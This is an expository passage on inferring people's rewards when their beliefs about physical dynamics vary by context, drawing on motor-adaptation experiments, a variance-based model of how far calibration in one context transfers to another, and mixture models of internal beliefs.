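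Predictions can also fail because people are inconsistent, so the learner should present some choices more than once within each task. If someone gives the same answer to a repeated two-way choice 76 percent of the time, even a perfect model can predict their answers at most 86 percent of the time. Without an estimate of this limit, poor predictions are hard to interpret, as with the pendulum drawings.

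Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, ran a test of this kind on ten people's judgments of faces. People picked the more familiar of two faces in one task and the odd one out of three in the other. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate which facial shapes that person expected to see. Estimates from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out choices about as well as estimates from the odd-one-out task did. Estimates for the same person from different tasks were also more alike than estimates for different people from the same task.

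People repeated their own answers only 76 percent of the time in the familiarity task and 62 percent in the other. The most consistent people had the most similar estimates across tasks, which suggests that erratic answers caused much of the remaining difference. With ten people, the study could have missed a modest difference between the tasks. It measured expectations about faces rather than beliefs about how things move, but the method would work for dynamics too. *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior* (Caplette and Turk-Browne, 2024) also predicted behaviour in a new task, using reconstructions of how people picture visual concepts.

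Similar behaviour in two contexts isn't enough to show that people use one model in both. *Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* found that people learned in much the same way in two visual contexts, but two separate models could have produced the same result. The study therefore trained people to compensate for a 30-degree rotation in one context and then switched them to the other, where the learning carried over.

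The learner should also compare its predictions with those of two simpler models, one using the true dynamics and the other using the average person's beliefs. Otherwise, calibration may seem to explain a success that any roughly accurate model would have had, as with catching and releasing the pendulum ball.

Even with unlimited data, the learner can only run the test on a substitute task, because it doesn't know the goal in the target task. A success is stronger evidence about the target task when the substitute resembles it more closely.

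### Matching the tasks

The calibration task, the substitute task and the target task should have the same content, display, response format, goal and preceding trials, because each of these can change the model people use. To interpret how someone aims a hose, the learner should calibrate with water rather than a ball. If the person will push moving objects by hand, the learner should not calibrate with still diagrams or key presses.

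The person's goal is hard to match during calibration because the learner is still trying to infer it. The learner can calibrate under each goal it thinks plausible, such as the café and the library, and check whether the fitted model changes. For preceding trials, the training experiment with balance beams suggests that any feedback during calibration should have the same mix of outcomes as the target. Leaving out feedback avoids teaching the person a new rule, but they may then start learning when they reach the target.

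Instructions need to match as well. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) had people move a hidden hand towards a target. A cursor appeared 1.5 seconds later, rotated by an angle that grew slowly to 70 degrees. The researchers told one group about the rotation in advance and told another only that people's movements tend to drift towards a repeated direction. Both groups compensated equally well. But when everyone was then asked to reach straight for the target, the group told about drift missed by about 9 degrees more than people who had heard neither explanation, while the group told about the rotation missed by about 6 degrees less.

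Wang and colleagues think the first group blamed the rotation for their errors and the second blamed their own bodies. The second group also skipped a practice round with a sudden rotation, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference. A learner that had watched only the rotation phase would have made the same forecast for both groups because it couldn't have told them apart.

Some direct evidence also suggests that more similar tasks give more similar measurements. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks and fitted a model to each person's choices in each task. One task had more in common with each of the other two than they had with each other. People's parameters in one task predicted their parameters in another more often for the two more similar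 pairs of tasks than for the third pair.

Matching the calibration task to the target removes most of calibration's appeal, because a measurement that is valid only for nearly identical tasks has to be repeated for every new target. Sometimes the learner can't set up a copy of the target with a known goal.

### How much one context reveals about another

When the tasks don't match, the learner can still estimate how far to trust a measurement. Let $b_{ij}$ be person $i$'s belief about some quantity in context $j$, and split it into three parts:

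$$b_{ij} = \mu_j + p_i + c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average belief in that context, $p_i$ is a personal part that follows the person everywhere, and $c_{ij}$ is specific to that person in that context. Across people, the personal part has variance $P$ and the specific part has variance $C$. If the parts are independent and follow bell curves, and the learner has measured the belief in context A perfectly, its best forecast for context B is

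$$\hat b_{iB} = \mu_B + \frac{P}{P+C}\,(b_{iA} - \mu_A)$$

and the variance of the error is

$$P + C - \frac{P^2}{P+C}$$

Suppose people expect a puck to slide 10 metres on average in both contexts, $P = C = 1$, and one person expects 12 in context A. The weight is 0.5, so the learner should forecast 11 for context B. Calibration reduces its uncertainty about this person in context B from 2 to 1.5. More trials in context A can't reduce it further, because 1.5 is already the uncertainty that remains after a perfect measurement there.

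Ordinary calibration transfer would forecast 12. Its average squared error is $2C$, the variance of the difference between two specific parts, which is 2 here. That is no better than forecasting the population average of 10 for everyone. Carrying a belief over unchanged is more accurate than using the population average only if $P$ is larger than $C$.

Measuring the person in more contexts helps because the context-specific parts average out. With $n$ contexts, the remaining variance is $C + PC/(nP + C)$.

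| Contexts measured | Weight on the person's average deviation | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 |

The variance never falls below $C$, so a learner that needs more accuracy than this has to measure in the target context itself.

To find the weight, researchers would measure many people's beliefs in two contexts. If the measurements are precise, the correlation between the two sets of beliefs is $P/(P+C)$. Measurement error lowers this correlation just as context-specific variation does, so researchers would need repeated measurements to separate the two. For example, when $P$ and $C$ are both 1, measurement error with a variance of 1 lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.33.

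Nobody seems to have estimated $P$ and $C$ for beliefs about dynamics in this way. Eckstein and colleagues come closest, but they measured how people learn and choose, not what they believe about dynamics. Decision noise in one task partly predicted decision noise in another, though less well than the precision of the estimates would have allowed. Learning rates in one task did not detectably predict those in another. Average learning rates after a reward also differed, at 0.22, 0.77 and 0.07 in the three tasks, so even a learner that uses no information about the individual needs a separate average for each context.

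The forecast is most useful as a prior. Wei and colleagues use a prior that a person's beliefs are near the truth. A learner could instead center the prior on $\hat b_{iB}$, with the remaining variance as its uncertainty, and report a range of possible preferences. If log-odds of 0.8 could come from any contrast between 0.3 and 0.7, the preference lies between about 1.1 and 2.7. If the contrast might be negative, the learner can't determine which bin the person prefers, which is useful for an assistant to know.

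However, a bell curve is a poor description of someone who switches between rules. If their contrast is 0.8 on half of occasions and −0.4 on the other half, the average is 0.2, a belief they never hold. To model them, the learner needs information about what triggers the switch.

### Keeping several models

*Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) presents a detailed theory of such switching in motor learning. It proposes that people store a separate memory of the dynamics for each context they have met and continually estimate which context they are in.

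Someone lifting a milk carton might have one memory for full cartons, which need a force of 10 newtons, and one for empty cartons, which need 2. The theory describes each lift in four steps:

1. They judge how probable each context is from what happened before and from cues such as the carton's appearance. Say they give 0.7 to full and 0.3 to empty.
2. They average the memories using these weights, and lift with a force of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 newtons.
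3. They feel the result and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the carton flies up in a way that is 12 times as likely with an empty one, the probability of empty rises to 0.84. If no stored context explains what they felt, they may create a new memory.
4. They update every memory in proportion to the probability of its context, so the memory for empty cartons changes most.

On the next lift of the same carton, they would use about 3.3 newtons even if neither memory had changed. Heald and colleagues call this *apparent learning*, as opposed to *proper learning*, in which the memories change.

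Their main experiment tested the theory against an older one, in which a fast and a slow learning process always contribute to movement in the same way. People reached for a target while holding the handle of a robot arm that could push their hand sideways. On some trials, the robot confined the hand to a straight channel and recorded how hard the person pressed against the channel's walls. Because the goal was clear, this force showed what push they expected, so it is close to a direct measurement of $\hat T$.

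After 50 trials without a push, people had 125 trials with a push in one direction and 15 with a push the other way, which brought their expectations back to about zero. A long run of channel trials followed. In the first group of eight people, the expectation of the original push briefly returned by itself. Another eight people felt the original push in place of the third and fourth channel trials. These two trials brought the expectation back strongly, and it lasted until the end of the experiment, whereas the older theory predicts that it would fade fast. The contextual model fitted better for six of the eight people in each group, after a penalty for its extra parameters.

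The groups were small, but the effect suggests that a reward learner could seriously misjudge what people believe. After the 15 opposite trials, an observer would have concluded that people no longer expected the original push. But they still had a model of that push, and two trials were enough to make them use it again.

A second experiment tested whether one trial can change several memories at once. Twenty-four people learned to expect a push to one side at one target and the opposite push at another. The researchers then mixed up the pairs and measured how much a single trial changed what people expected at the first target. After training, the change was largest when the trial used the first target and its usual push, smallest when it used the other target and the other push, and in between when it combined one target with the other's push. Calibrating a person in one context can therefore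 change their beliefs in a similar one.

Contextual inference doesn't explain all motor learning. Wang and colleagues gave people one-minute breaks during training. When people were learning to adjust their aim, they lost 35 percent of what they had learned after the first break and about 15 percent after later ones, as contextual inference predicts if they grow surer of the context. A more automatic kind of correction fell by about 4 degrees after every break, which fitted a model of the cerebellum that contains no contexts. People also relearned to adjust their aim faster than they had first learned it, but relearned the automatic correction more slowly.

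Other researchers explain context effects without assuming that people infer contexts. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* proposes that cues gain influence by being paired with a push, as a bell comes to signal food, but this account does not cover spontaneous recovery or faster relearning. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* also has no explicit contexts, but like Heald and colleagues' model, it allows people's internal states to change without an immediate change in behaviour. A reward learner faces much the same difficulty whichever account is right.

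### Mixing models to infer a reward

A learner could copy this scheme by modeling the person as having several internal models $\hat T_1, \dots, \hat T_K$, with weights $w_k(x)$ that depend on observable features $x$ of the context. It would estimate the models from tasks with known goals, learn which features go with which model, and use the weights in the target task. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* describes how researchers can also fit parameters for each person, such as how often they expect the context to change.

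The learner has to decide how the models combine. In Heald and colleagues' theory, people average them:

$$\hat T_x = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\hat T_k$$

Someone who uses the weight rule on some balance beams and simulates others seems instead to pick one model at a time, which gives

$$P(a \mid s, x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,P_k(a \mid s)$$

where $P_k$ is the choice rule under model $k$. The difference matters most when preferences are strong. Take equal weights on contrasts of 0.8 and −0.4, and a preference of 10. A person who averages has a contrast of 0.2 and presses button 1 in 88 percent of choices. A person who switches presses it in 51 percent, because they are nearly certain to press it under one model and nearly certain not to under the other. If the learner took the second person for the first kind, it would infer a preference of about 0.2.

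Letting beliefs vary between tasks makes the reward harder to identify. In the row of seven squares, a learner that assumes one shared model needs 12 tasks with known goals before it has as many constraints as unknowns. With two shared models and one weight for each task, it needs 28. If each task can have its own unrestricted beliefs, the learner can't reach that point with any number of tasks.

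Even if both models have been measured perfectly, behavior in the target task may not reveal which one the person is using. The 31 percent rate in the button example fits both a contrast of 0.8 with a preference of −1 and a contrast of −0.4 with a preference of 2. Suppose the learner considers only those two preferences, gives them equal prior probability, and gives the first model a weight of 0.7 based on the context. It will then assign 70 percent probability to the first explanation, and observing a thousand more presses won't change that figure because both explanations predict the same rate. A learner that had only the wrong model would instead become certain of the wrong preference.

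The learner could break the tie by adding a known reward inside the target task. If it pays a bonus $b$ whenever the ball lands in the red bin, the log-odds become $c(D + b)$. With a bonus of 1, a person with a contrast of 0.8 and a preference of −1 would press button 1 in 50 percent of choices, up from 31. A person with a contrast of −0.4 and a preference of 2 would press it in 23 percent, down from 31. The learner can infer the contrast from how choices respond to the bonus, and then work out the preference. This requires control over payments in the target task and assumes that the bonus doesn't itself prompt the person to think harder and use a different model.

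Sometimes the learner doesn't have to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that certain predictions about behaviour in changed circumstances are the same for every reward that fits the data. An observer who only wants to predict which button the person will press tomorrow in the same context doesn't need to know why they press it.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

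Recent work has produced most of the parts of such a learner, but none of it infers people's rewards using a mixture of beliefs about dynamics. *SPIRE* (2026) gives an artificial agent several predictive models and lets it choose among them by their accumulated errors. When the current model keeps failing, the agent makes small test movements to find out which context it is in. A reward learner could do something similar by adding a few trials with a known goal whenever its predictions fail. However, the agent in *SPIRE* uses this method to control its own movements, not to interpret someone else's.

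Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning from imperfect people, including the one by Reddy and colleagues, assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. Their method drops that assumption for people who are still learning, but someone who switches models whenever the context changes may never settle on one. The data-driven method in *Supervised Reward Inference* needs examples from people who behave like those it will later interpret, which again raises the problem of matching contexts.

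Two other projects let the reward vary instead of the beliefs. In *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), an agent blends several sets of preferences according to the context it infers, using the same mathematical structure as models that vary beliefs. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recordings of people pointing at targets and lets the weight of each goal, such as keeping acceleration low, change during the movement. Its predictions of joint angles were off by 9.6 degrees on average, compared with 15.4 for an earlier method with fixed weights.

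The better fit could mean that people's priorities changed in mid-reach, or that their expectations about their arm did. A learner with fixed beliefs and flexible rewards could fit a change in expectations just as well, but would model it as a change in what people wanted. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what people expect while holding the goal fixed, as Heald and colleagues did with two pushes of a robot arm.
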